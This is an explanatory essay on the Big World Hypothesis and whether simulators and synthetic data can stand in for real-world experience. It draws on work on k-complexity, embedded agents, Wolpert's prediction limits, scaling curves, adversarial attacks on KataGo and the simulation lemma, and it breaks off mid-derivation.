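# The Big World Hypothesis and the Limits of Simulated Training Data

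## What does the Big World Hypothesis say about simulated training data?

The Big World Hypothesis is the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude more complex than any AI system acting in it. It was proposed by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, computer scientists who worked together at the University of Alberta. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that Sutton helped found, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Javed and Sutton first used the hypothesis to argue about learning algorithms. In 2026 they extended it to training data, arguing that any simulator is a small world, so an AI system that learns from one will miss or be mistaken about much that matters in the real world.

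### A delivery robot and its world

In a robot that carries parcels along city pavements, the agent is the control system, which receives observations, chooses actions and may learn from the results. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and its observations come from. It includes kerbs, rain, dogs and pedestrians, as well as the robot's own wheels and motors, which the control system can command but not redesign. The environment's state at any moment is all the facts that bear on what can happen next, and the robot's cameras capture only part of it. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a programme for building agents of this kind, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) explicitly do not expect the observation to give complete information about the state. They also add a reward signal, a single number at each step, and define the agent's goal as maximising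 the total reward over time. The robot might receive a point for delivering a parcel and a large penalty for a collision.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as slowing down when a child is near. Value is the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation under a given policy. A robot stuck behind a locked gate with nine parcels left to deliver is in a low-value situation. Capacity is how much the agent can store and compute, and researchers measure it in different ways.

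*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) provides a compact notation for this. The agent's history h is the record of everything it has done and observed. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after that history. The environment is a function ρ(o | h, a), which gives the probability that observation o follows when the agent takes action a after history h. A policy's performance λ is the average reward per step that it earns in the long run.

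A simulator is a program that produces the observations an environment would give in response to actions. It is a substitute for ρ, written ρ̂. The robot's makers might build one with virtual streets, pedestrians and a rule for how tyres grip wet stone, and let the policy practise there a million times before it delivers a real parcel. A world model does the same job, but the makers train it on data, such as video from earlier robots, instead of writing it by hand. Simulated data are training data that come from a simulator, a world model or another AI model. Synthetic data are simulated data in the form of text, problems or tasks, such as ten thousand invented complaints for the language model that answers the robot's customers. (Sutton and Javed use "synthetic data" for all simulated data.) A mismatch is any difference between the simulator and the world. It may be a wrong parameter (too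 much grip), a missing mechanism (motor wear) or a missing situation (a street market).

### The hypothesis and its rival

*The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (Javed and Sutton, 2024) says that an agent in a big world does not perceive the whole state and cannot represent the right value or action for every state. The delivery robot does not see the cyclist behind the van, and even with a perfect view of the city it could not store the best move for every arrangement of traffic, weather and people, so it has to approximate. Slides from a University of Edinburgh course on reinforcement learning quote the one-sentence version of the hypothesis, that in many decision-making problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment.

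Javed and Sutton oppose the view that many real problems have simple solutions and that an over-parameterised network has ample capacity to represent them. Such a network has far more adjustable weights than the problem needs. Anyone who holds this view can reasonably hope to train the robot once, thoroughly, and then keep its weights fixed.

Javed and Sutton do not claim that every problem is big. Finding the roots of a quadratic equation is a small problem, since one short formula solves every case. The value function of Go, which assigns a value to every board position, is a big one. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are up to 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, and no computer could hold a table with an entry for each. Javed and Sutton present the hypothesis as a claim about which problems matter, so a problem that turns out to have a simple solution falls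 outside it and is not a counterexample. But anyone applying the hypothesis to parcel delivery, or to any other task, must first show that the task is big.

Javed and Sutton give two reasons why faster computers may not let agents catch up with the world. First, sensors improve along with computers and deliver more data. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction sends four times as many pixels. Second, the world itself grows more complex, partly because other agents in it run on the same faster machines. The argument from sensors looks weaker, since the robot's makers can keep the old camera if it is good enough for parcels. The argument from growing complexity is strong wherever an agent deals with systems that improve as it does, but much weaker for the rest of the environment, such as a wet kerb, which is no more complicated today than it was thirty years ago.

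### From an argument about algorithms to one about data

Sutton says the idea had been around Alberta for five or ten years. In economics, Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* makes a similar distinction. A learning problem is a small world if it has far fewer possible states than the learner's memory can hold, and a big world otherwise. In Leung's model, the best learner in a small world reasons almost exactly as probability theory prescribes, while in a big world, habits that look like errors, such as persistent overconfidence, can be optimal.

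Dong and colleagues proved that a simple agent can reach some level of competence in any environment, even one far more complex than it can represent, such as the physical world or the World Wide Web. The time it needs depends on how complex its own summary of its situation is, and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on how complex the environment is. Its lasting loss stays within a constant multiple of the distortion that the summary introduces.

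The Alberta Plan then built a research programme around agents in a "vastly more complex world", and Javed named the hypothesis in a talk in March 2023. According to the talk's abstract, in the *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the agent cannot represent the best policy and its values "even in the limit of infinite data". The agent therefore lacks capacity, and flawless data from the real world would not change that, so the hypothesis in this form has no bearing on where the data come from. Javed concluded that the promising algorithms are those that learn continually and use little computation. Later work has kept the focus on algorithms. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues attempted a formal version of the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), and *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) called for test environments in which the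 best possible agent never stops learning.

Sutton used the hypothesis to argue for OaK ("options and knowledge"), a proposed agent design in which, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually. In galtay's published notes on his 2025 conference talk, Sutton uses the hypothesis to favour learning at run time over building in knowledge at design time. The same year, in *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how an agent would learn all the details of a new job. Sutton answered that people become useful at work because they encounter their own particular part of the world, which nobody could have put into them in advance. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he argued at MIT that, even leaving aside the physical world, truly modelling other people is intractable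 because their minds are as complex as one's own.

In July 2026 the hypothesis became the basis of a business. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The lab's algorithms are meant to learn from experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying data. Both men therefore have a financial interest in the claim that large fixed data sets will fall short.

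### The case against synthetic data

They made that claim most bluntly in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in 2026 (Sutton mentions that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day). The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said that AI companies are turning to synthetic data because the internet's supply of human text is finite. When she asked whether this was a general method that makes good use of computation, the kind Sutton has favoured since his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he called it "just a big mistake".

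Sutton and Javed gave different reasons why simulated training data is limited, and one reason could hold without the other. Sutton's reason is that the data will be wrong. He argued that anyone who writes a program to generate data writes a little program, and a little program makes a small world. He said no synthetic data will capture how a drone interacts with its surroundings, or the friction and wear in a robot's motors. He also saw no way to get synthetic data on what his interviewers were thinking, which was what mattered to him at that moment.

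Javed's complaint is that synthetic data requires human labour. A program can easily generate data that make a system worse, so someone has to tell good data from bad, and at present, he said, humans do this. Huang objected that the training results show which data set helped more. Javed replied by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. He then imagined a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. In principle, the drone could learn to do this alone from its own flights. To train it on synthetic data, he thought, one would first have to hire experts who know what the right echoes are, and data from fifty simulated universes could not replace them.

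Javed concedes that the drone might well learn from the right data once experts have produced them. His echolocation example therefore concerns only the cost of producing the data and who does the work. His objection would no longer hold if AI systems could design and check training data without people. Sutton's would still hold, because a simulator written by a machine is just as small compared with the world as one written by a person.

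Javed and Sutton's argument requires only that the world be massively more complex than any agent, which is how Sutton defines the hypothesis. At other points, Javed calls the world "infinitely big" and Sutton calls it infinitely complex.

### The argument, step by step

Put in order, the hypothesis and the interview give an argument of four steps:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it.
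2. Any simulator that agents build is smaller than the world.
3. Data from the simulator therefore omit things that happen in the world, or misstate them.
4. Those omissions and errors matter so much that an agent must go on learning from the world itself.

Sutton thinks it is obvious that the world is much bigger than any agent, because the world contains many other agents. Suppose an agent can store C bits, and N other agents each store C bits that can't be deduced from anything else. A full description of the world then takes at least N × C bits, so with a thousand other agents it takes at least a thousand times what the agent can store. Javed makes the same point by arguing that if the two largest systems in the world are equally complex, neither can model the other. These arguments show that an agent can't hold a complete copy of the world, but they don't establish how much of that copy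 a parcel robot would use.

A simulator is smaller than the world because its builders and their computers are a small part of the world. But it doesn't have to be smaller than the agent that trains in it. A data centre can simulate a city far more complex than a delivery robot's onboard computer, and that city would be a big world for the robot.

It does not follow from the Big World Hypothesis alone that a simulator is wrong because it is smaller than the world. Go, Javed and Sutton's own example, is a big world by their standard because no agent can store its value function. Yet the rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that follows them simulates the game perfectly. When Sutton explains in the interview why the program AlphaGo was able to beat the world's best players, he says that in games we know the model. A problem can be big because the best way to act is too complicated to store,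 or because the workings of the environment are too complicated to write down. Only the second makes a simulator wrong. Pavements, motors and customers are plausibly big in both ways, whereas board games and formal mathematics are big only in the first.

The last step is an empirical claim, and whether it is true can depend on the task. For example, reasoning about the size of the world can't show whether motor wear makes a robot drop parcels.

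### Incomplete, wrong, insufficient

People who debate this argument, including Sutton and Javed, tend to shift between three criticisms of simulated data. The data are incomplete if situations that occur in the world never occur in the simulator. They are wrong if the simulator contains a situation but gives an action different consequences there than it has in the world, so that ρ̂(o | h, a) differs from ρ(o | h, a). They are insufficient for a task if a policy trained on them earns less reward in the real environment than the task requires. The first two criticisms overlap a little, since a simulator without dogs also makes a clear pavement too likely. Insufficiency differs from both because it depends on the task.

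Sutton's examples of friction and wear show that simulators are incomplete or wrong, but whether they are also insufficient depends on the robot and its job. An exact simulation of a single street in dry weather is badly incomplete, but it may be enough for a robot that works only on that street and only when it is dry. A simulator that overstates tyre grip by two per cent is wrong, but the error may never affect a robot that brakes early.

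A simulator that leaves out a single mechanism can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Dong and colleagues describe a service station where each customer pays $1. The operator, an artificial agent, can serve fast, which costs 50 cents per time step and always finishes within the step, or slowly, which is free but has only an even chance of finishing in each step. Customers tell others about the service, so the rate at which new ones arrive depends on the longest wait among the last dozen served. Always serving fast is the best policy and earns 50 cents per step. An agent that estimates the arrival rate from its records, and assumes the rate will stay fixed, never leaves the slow mode. A simulator built on the same assumption would teach the same mistake to any agent trained in it. The learning agent that Dong and colleagues designed does discover that good service attracts customers. It has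 no model of the customers' minds and stores only whether someone is waiting, how well each of its two actions has worked in each case, how often it has tried them, and the time.

This result supports Sutton less than it first seems to, because learning from real consequences doesn't always reveal the missing mechanism, which here is human behaviour. Dong and colleagues tested another agent that experimented in the environment itself by occasionally serving a customer fast, and it also stayed in the slow mode. Presumably one fast visit doesn't change the longest of the last dozen waits, so the agent's real experience was too limited a sample to reveal the mechanism.

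Any real agent's experience is incomplete for the same reason that a simulator is. A delivery robot that has worked in one district for a year has seen a tiny part of the world, with no earthquake, perhaps no snow, and few of the accidents its makers most want it to avoid. A simulator may cover rare dangers better, because engineers can safely stage a thousand collisions in it. Incompleteness alone is therefore not a reason to reject simulated data. But the consequences in real experience come from ρ itself, so they are not wrong in the way a simulator's can be, though they can go out of date. Real experience is also concentrated on the part of the world where the agent happens to be. Sutton considers this essential, because an agent that must approximate should fit its approximation to where it is.

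Javed and Sutton still want agents to use simulators. The Alberta Plan gives every agent a transition model, a learned account of what follows from each action, which the agent uses to imagine outcomes and plan. "The agents should learn from simulators, but simulators they make themselves," Javed says in the interview. A simulator that fits inside an agent is smaller than the agent, and so even further from the size of the world than one that fills a data centre. Javed prefers it anyway, so size can't be his main objection to simulators made by people. He prefers it because the agent can correct it through continual learning, by changing its own weights while in use, whereas a simulator made by people improves only when people notice errors. When Huang brought up self-driving cars trained largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers must have gone back and forth between simulator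 and road, correcting the simulator against what happened on the road. He objects that this takes a large team of engineers, and asks why the agent should not make the corrections itself.

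## Is the world really too big for any agent to model?

No agent can hold a full copy of a world that contains many other agents like it, but a delivery robot only needs to predict what will happen around it well enough to do its job. The argument's first step would therefore be more useful if it were about how much prediction error remains when an agent makes the best possible use of its limited capacity, and how quickly that error falls as capacity grows.

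### Capacity and error

Kumar, Jeon, Lewandowski and Van Roy put this into mathematics in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. Their agent takes no actions and only predicts. At any step it has a history H, which here contains only observations, and it keeps a state U, which it updates with each new one. Its capacity c is a limit on how much the state retains of the history:

I(H; U) ≤ c

The left side is the mutual information between H and U, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A robot that remembers only whether it rained yesterday retains at most one bit, however long its history. The definition does not limit how much the agent computes.

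Kumar and colleagues measure an agent's error by comparing two forecasts of the next observation, one that uses the whole history and one that uses only the agent's state. The error is the average gap between the two forecasts over the long run, where the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A fair coin toss adds nothing to the error, because even the whole history doesn't help predict it. L(c) is the lowest error that any agent with capacity c can achieve.

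An environment is k-complex if L(c), the lowest possible error for an agent with capacity c, is Θ(1/c^k), which means that it shrinks in proportion to 1/c^k, up to a constant factor. Ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth if k = 1, a hundredth if k = 2, and about a third if k = ½. In simpler environments the error falls exponentially, for example as e^(−c/10). At that rate, an agent with capacity 10 has an error of 0.37 and one with capacity 100 has an error of about 0.00005, so there is little reason to build one with capacity 1,000. In a 1-complex environment the errors of these three agents might be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the largest agent still has a tenth of the error of the next largest.

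Kumar and colleagues describe this as having no diminishing returns to capacity, which is true only when improvement is measured as a ratio. Increasing capacity from 10 to 100 reduces error by 0.09. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 reduces error by 0.009, a hundredth as much per unit of added capacity. In a k-complex environment, a large enough finite agent can still get its error below any level above zero. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable for parcel delivery, an agent with capacity 100 is big enough, even though no agent will ever predict the world perfectly.

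To such a limited agent, a world that never changes can seem to change all the time. Suppose that a city's thousand streets stay the same for ever and that a robot can remember ten of them. Whenever it returns to a street it has forgotten, the kerbs and gates there are news again. Kumar and colleagues call an environment non-stationary with respect to an agent if, however long the agent runs, its next observation keeps containing information about later ones that its state lacks. A robot with room for all thousand streets would learn the city once and then find nothing new. (The rules of Go never change either, yet in an experiment that Sutton published in 2007, a Go program gained by continuing to adjust as it played.)

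Even if the world is too big for a small agent to model, the best such agent doesn't necessarily keep learning for ever. Kumar and colleagues point out an exception, in which all parts of the history are equally informative about the future. If a dispatcher sends the robot to streets at random, any ten streets are as useful to remember as any other ten, so the robot loses nothing by keeping the ten it has. Continuing to learn helps if the robot works in one neighbourhood for weeks and then moves to another. The argument for endless learning therefore holds only if the world is too big to remember and the recent past is the best guide to the near future. Kumar and colleagues think the real world is like this, which seems right for most jobs, though their definitions don't establish it.

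They also proved that an agent's error splits exactly into forgetting and what they call implasticity. Forgetting is useful information that the agent had and dropped, and implasticity is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to take in. An agent that stops learning in an environment that is non-stationary for it will always suffer from implasticity.

### A big world from a tiny program

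Kumar and colleagues chose Rule 110, a cellular automaton, as an example of a big world. It consists of a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a list of eight outcomes specifies all the rules of this world. The list is 01101110, which is the number 110 written in binary. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, on an infinite row, can carry out any computation a computer can.

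When an agent observes only part of the row, the hidden cells still influence the visible ones, and that influence travels one cell per step. In the experiment, the row had 32 cells joined into a ring, and neural networks observed 16 of them. Within eight steps, the hidden cells could affect every visible one, and the networks had to predict the visible cells up to 16 steps ahead. Each run lasted 100 steps and started from a row that spelled out a whole number in binary, and the next run started from the next number. At the longer horizons, doubling a network's capacity, by making it deeper or wider, roughly halved its error, which is close to what k = 1 predicts. Some networks gradually lost the ability to learn unless the training method pulled their weights back towards their starting values.

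The experiment illustrates the definition but is weak evidence that big worlds behave this way. The exact state of a ring of 32 cells fits in 32 bits, and if left alone the ring must repeat itself within 2^32 steps, or about 4.3 billion. A modest agent could therefore in principle reach zero error, which never happens in a truly k-complex world. The number of layers in a network is also not the same as the information limit c. Kumar and colleagues write only that the curve "approximates" k-complexity.

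The cellular automaton Rule 110 casts doubt on Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that a little program makes a small world. Few programs are smaller, yet when it runs on an infinite row of cells with unknown contents, no finite agent will ever model all of its behaviour.

Such a world is big partly because so much of it is hidden. If an agent knows the whole starting row and the row is simple, the rule and the number of steps determine everything that follows, so the world contains very few bits of information. But the agent may have no faster way to work out the millionth step than to run the 999,999 before it. If it lacks the computing time to do that, it can learn something from the output that it couldn't work out from the code.

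Sutton could correctly reply that Rule 110 may be big but still isn't our world. A robot that practised on rows of zeros and ones would learn nothing about wet kerbs, however long it practised. But this reply changes his objection. A short program can make a big world, and the problem is now that this world differs from ours. We then need to know where the simulator and the real world differ and whether the agent's job depends on those differences, neither of which can be determined from the length of the program.

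### Agents made of the same cells as their world

In k-complexity, the researcher decides how small the agent is. Lewandowski and colleagues objected that limits of this kind can be arbitrary, and that the information limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. In December 2025 they proposed a model of an embedded agent, one that runs inside the world it acts in, so that the limit would follow from the embedding.

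Their environments are universal, meaning that they can run any algorithm, and local, meaning that every small piece changes by the same rule and depends only on its surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built working computers out of patterns on this grid, so a pattern can also be an agent. Some of the agent's cells receive input from outside, some produce output, and the rest are its internal state. If the input cells contain everything from outside that can affect the internal state over the next k steps, the agent is in the standard position of a reinforcement learner, which observes part of a larger state, updates its memory and acts.

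An agent made of finitely many cells has finitely many internal states. With ten two-colour cells it has 1,024, so if its input never changes, it can't produce a sequence that runs for more than 1,024 steps before it starts to repeat. Adding cells raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an agent needs some minimum size and may need several steps of the environment to complete one of its own. It is therefore generally coarser and slower than the world around it.

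This argument is sound, but most of its conclusion follows directly from the setup, since any finite pattern is smaller than an infinite grid. A pocket calculator is also a finite pattern in a much larger world. Some numbers are too long for it, but it still adds up a shopping bill perfectly.

To get from limited capacity to continual learning, Lewandowski and colleagues introduced a goal that they call interactivity:

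interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here "future" and "past" are the agent's own inputs and outputs, and K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when it can also read the past. A robot that drives in circles forever has low interactivity because its future is simple. A robot that turns at random also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A robot that follows long, complex routes based on its earlier deliveries has high interactivity.

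Their first theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the greatest possible interactivity in terms of capacity. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search by brute force for the next output that would score best. The upper bound relies on the idea that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than itself. This seems to hold only if the agent produces its own inputs. An environment that sent the same billion random digits twice would give even a tiny agent an enormous score, because the second sequence is complex but completely predictable from the first.

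The second theorem, which they label "Big World", is that an agent that seeks to maximise interactivity is limited by its finite capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could. No program can compute K in general, so for this theorem they replace it with the errors of a predictor that the agent trains on its own behaviour. They freeze one copy of the predictor and let another keep learning along the same sequence. The agent's score is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. If learning stops, the copies are identical and the score is zero.

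An agent with this goal must keep learning because the goal rewards learning. The theorem does not apply to a robot that gets a point per parcel. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate about a link to ordinary rewards. They suggest that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour with the same level or less.

They then tested which networks can pursue the goal. The agent had no outside world and observed only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One version chose its actions with a deep ReLU network, the common kind, in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The other used a deep linear network, which leaves out that step and so can compute only what a single linear layer can. The ReLU version collapsed, and its actions lost any predictable structure. The linear version sustained its interactivity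 by producing a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow only briefly. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

Oddly, the network that could represent less did better, which probably reflects training difficulties more than capacity. The training method worked through ten imagined steps with up to four layers each, in effect a network up to 40 layers deep, and Lewandowski and colleagues write that the resulting instability could partly explain the gap. The predictor was linear in both versions, which may also have favoured a linear policy. The experiment had no environment, so it can't show whether any environment is too big to model.

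### Questions that no device can answer

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, has long worked on proving limits to prediction. His paper *On the computational capabilities of physical systems* (2000) showed that no computer, even an infinitely fast one, can be guaranteed to predict the behaviour of every system outside it before that behaviour occurs.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a later version with a two-sentence proof. A device here is anything that gives an answer after someone sets it up with a yes-or-no question about the universe. The device will be wrong if it is asked whether its answer to that same question will be "no". If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it didn't answer "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because it did. The device's answer is a physical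 fact, so there is always at least one fact about the universe that the device can't be sure of getting right. Adding a second device to handle such questions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the pair.

Another theorem in that work shows that two predicting devices can't both be infallible about each other, provided that setting up one never restricts how someone can set up the other. Suppose the devices are called Alice and Bob. Bob is asked whether Alice will say "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob will say "no". If both were right, Bob's answer would have to be the same as Alice's and also its opposite. Javed claimed that two equally complex systems can't model each other at all. Wolpert's result is weaker, since it allows one of the two to predict the other, and it doesn't depend on their size. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he traced the limits to the fact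 that a predicting device is part of the universe it makes predictions about. They would hold even in a small, finite universe with no chaos or quantum mechanics.

These limits on certainty rule out a device that is right about everything. They don't rule out a robot that correctly predicts what 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians will do, and such a robot doesn't need to handle trick questions about its own answers.

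However, a more recent paper, Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), proved that a computer can simulate the whole universe that contains it, itself included, up to any chosen moment. The proof requires, among other things, that a computer could in principle calculate how the universe evolves and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions. The computer finishes the simulation only after the moment it is simulating. In Wolpert's example, the computer's memory can also grow without limit while the rest of the universe is finite, whereas the Big World Hypothesis assumes that the world is much larger than the agent.

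A robot that has to brake now can't wait for a slow computation, but delay matters much less for training data, which a computer can generate slowly. A training simulator has to give the robot's actions the right kind of consequences, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen in the street tomorrow. None of Wolpert's theorems rules out such a simulator.

These proofs make it hard to deny the first step of Javed and Sutton's argument, that a finite agent in a large enough world will always miss something. But the proofs don't show that what it misses matters to any useful task. The missing facts could be the positions of individual raindrops, and a model that is poor almost everywhere can still be accurate where a task needs it to be.

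### Scaling curves

The best evidence that something in the real world is k-complex comes from language models. Kumar and colleagues took the idea for their definition from the scaling curves published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. In those experiments, a model's error on new text fell as a power of its size and of the amount of training data or computation, whereas in many classical statistical problems error would fall exponentially. Hoffmann's team fitted their results with a constant plus terms that shrink as models and data grow. The constant represents the unpredictability of text itself, which k-complexity excludes from the error. The term for model size has an exponent of about one third, so using ten times as many parameters cuts that term by slightly more than half.

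In 2025, Lewandowski and colleagues still counted larger capacity as a major source of progress in machine learning, and gave this as a reason not to fix a limit on an agent's size. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton agreed that language models had scaled enormously, but argued that the finite supply of internet text eventually limits them. If he is right, the current obstacle is a shortage of data, and scaling curves can't easily show what even larger models would gain from an unlimited supply.

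One would expect power laws if the world were k-complex, but other explanations fit them too. L(c) is the error of the best possible agent, while the curves show the errors of networks that people have actually trained. A better learning method might make the error fall much faster. Each curve also covers a limited range of sizes, and a very large but finite world would look the same over that range. The curves also average over all kinds of text, so a model could keep getting better at predicting obscure surnames long after it had become good enough to answer a delivery company's customers. The curves support the view that human writing is too rich for today's models to learn fully, but Javed and Sutton need evidence for a stronger claim.

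### Blind spots in perfect simulations of Go

A Go simulator reproduces the game exactly. The program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself in simulation, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, and it plays far better than any human professional. It still has weaknesses that an amateur can understand.

Wang and colleagues found the best-known weakness in the Go program KataGo and described it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it in time. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search is usually measured in "visits". About 64 visits are enough for superhuman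 play. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against a version that used 4,096 visits, and could still beat KataGo when it used ten million. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined how well defences could work. In December 2022, KataGo's developer had begun using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08 per cent. This worked well against the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and, as *Beyond the Board* reports, 27 per cent at 65,536. Another adversary exploited a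 different kind of weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training. A new adversary that used a larger ring then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defended program, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, again with a ring. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and the same attack worked. The defences made attacks require more computation, especially when KataGo searched for longer, but none stopped a newly trained adversary.

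The program's approximations fail here, but lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main cause. People are limited agents too, and according to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs easily learn to handle rings. The failure is therefore weaker support for the Big World Hypothesis than it first seems, even though Go is Javed and Sutton's own example of a big problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only ever meets an opponent that plays exactly as it does. KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, so the program gets too little data on them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over.

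Of the three criticisms of simulated data, only incompleteness applies to KataGo's practice games as a record of Go. The games were accurate, since every move had its true consequences. Training on them was enough to beat human champions who played normally, but not an opponent who sought out ring positions. Playing with real boards and stones would not have helped, because the rules are the same. Different opponents did help, and some of the ring positions that KataGo's developer added to the training came from people who had discovered them while playing online.

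## When does an error in a simulator spoil what is learned in it?

Nobody can build a simulator of a street as exact as KataGo's simulator of Go, so an agent that will work on a street has to practise in a simulator with errors. Some of these errors do far more damage than others.

Consider a car that learns to brake in a simulator where μ, the friction coefficient between tyres and road, is 0.8. From a speed v, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops within a distance of

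v² / (2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the simulated car stops in about 25.5 metres. If its reward favours short journeys, it learns to brake at the last possible moment, 25.5 metres from an obstacle. On a real road where μ is 0.6, it needs 34 metres. In the first 25.5 metres the real brakes remove only three quarters of the car's energy of motion, and it hits the obstacle with the remaining quarter, at 10 m/s.

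The same error does no harm to a car that starts braking 40 metres away. If the simulator had instead used 0.6 when the true value was 0.8, the car would have stopped 8.5 metres too early and lost a little time. So the harm depends on the size and direction of the error and on the policy's safety margin. Training tends to remove that margin because it adds time and has no benefit in the simulator.

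### Wrong numbers, missing mechanisms and missing situations

The braking simulator has the right formula but the wrong value for μ, which measurement can correct. One test stop that takes 34 metres from 20 m/s shows that μ is 0.6.

An error in a simulator is harder to correct when several settings fit the same measurements. Suppose engineers record the delivery robot as it sets off, and it accelerates at 2 m/s². A 20 kg robot with a motor force of 40 newtons would do this, and so would a 30 kg robot with 60 newtons. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so more recordings of the same kind would still reveal only the ratio. With a 10 kg parcel on board, however, the two settings give different accelerations, 1.33 and 1.5 m/s². To tell which setting is right, the engineers need a different measurement, such as the robot's weight.

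Fitting a simulator to data can conceal a missing mechanism, because a parameter can compensate for it. If a braking simulator has no air resistance and engineers fit it to stops from high speed, the fitted friction will be too high to make up for the missing drag. The simulator will then match those recordings but overestimate braking at low speed. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, describes a similar limit. Its simplified fluid model leaves out effects such as the unsteady shedding of vortices, and is reliable only for roughly the moderate tail movements used to obtain its coefficients. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) adds that values fitted in one simulator may not work in another, which suggests that they are not simply the robot's true properties. Recordings from new conditions can expose a missing mechanism, but then someone has to add it, or the model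 has to be flexible enough to learn it.

If a simulator is missing a situation, correcting it requires data that contain that situation, and ordinary experience may not supply any. If something happens on one trip in 10,000, a thousand recorded trips have a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking without a single fall. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately, but in most of the simulators the robot fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes. Policies trained in those simulators fell in all 80 physics-based test episodes. The accuracy check couldn't have caught this problem, because the recordings used for it contained no falls either.

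### The simulation lemma

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits the combined effect of small simulator errors. Suppose the simulator and the world have the same states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1, and differ only in the consequences of actions. For a fixed policy, P(s′ | s) is the true probability that state s′ follows state s, and P̂(s′ | s) is the simulator's probability. The lemma assumes that the two distributions never differ by more than ε in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

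A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. If no single reward exceeds 1, a state's value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The true value V of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

The simulated value V̂ obeys the same equation with P̂. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves

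V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the cost of a mistake about the next state. The simulator puts at most a share ε of the probability in the wrong place, and the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most ε/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of the errors at later states. If Δ is the largest error at any state, this average can't exceed Δ. Therefore

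Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γΔ

and, after rearranging,

Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

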